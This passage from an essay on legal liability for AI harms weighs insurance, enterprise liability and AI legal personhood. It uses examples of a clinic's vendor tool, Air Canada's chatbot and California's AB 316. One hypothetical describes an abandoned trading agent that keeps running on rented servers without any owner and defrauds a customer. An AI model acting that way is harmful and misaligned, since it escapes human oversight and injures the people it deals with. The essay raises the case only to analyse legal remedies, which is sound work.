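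For physical injuries, enterprise liability and compulsory insurance would work better together than alone, because enterprise liability makes somebody liable and insurance ensures there is money to pay the claim. A clinic would then have less need to worry about whether its vendor will stay in business.

### Legal personhood for AI

If the law made an AI system a legal person, victims could sue the system itself. Custers and colleagues report that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested something like this for robots, but the European Commission did not take it up. Companies are a precedent, since they can owe money and lose lawsuits without having a mind.

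The best argument for making AI systems legal persons concerns systems with no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) predicts that autonomous agents will act in the economy with no responsible person or company behind them, and suggests holding such an agent itself accountable. Suppose an abandoned trading agent keeps running on rented servers, earns money and defrauds a customer. If the agent were a legal person, a court could order payment from its account without first identifying who set it up.

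The argument that AI systems must be legal persons for victims to get compensation is weak when the systems' owners are known. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that tort law treats AI systems as objects, much as it treats dogs, which cannot be liable for the injuries they cause. Dogs are unpredictable too, but the law of dogs works reasonably well because the owner pays.

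If an AI system were a legal person, who pays for the harm it causes would depend on who puts money into it. Suppose the clinic's vendor could register its tool as a separate person with $50,000, and a jury assigned the tool 30% of the fault for a $1,000,000 loss. The patient could collect only $50,000 of the tool's $300,000 share. The vendor would keep its profits elsewhere and have less reason to make the tool safe than it has now. Punishing the tool would achieve little, and one strategy adviser interviewed for *No One to Blame* doubted that it makes sense to punish a machine that nobody can rehabilitate. Lawmakers could require a large minimum fund, but that would amount to requiring the vendor to buy insurance, which they can do without creating a new legal person.

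Another objection is moral, because personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind an AI system. The vendor in this example would be trying to do that, as Air Canada did when it treated its chatbot as a separate entity. California's AB 316 reflects a similar concern. The objection is weaker for the ownerless trading agent, since personhood would not hide the responsibility of any identified human. Even there, a legislature could first require everyone who launches such an agent to register as its owner, and let courts seize an unregistered agent's money without making it a legal person. If lawmakers do grant personhood, the people who built and launched the system should stay liable, so that victims can sue them as well as the system.
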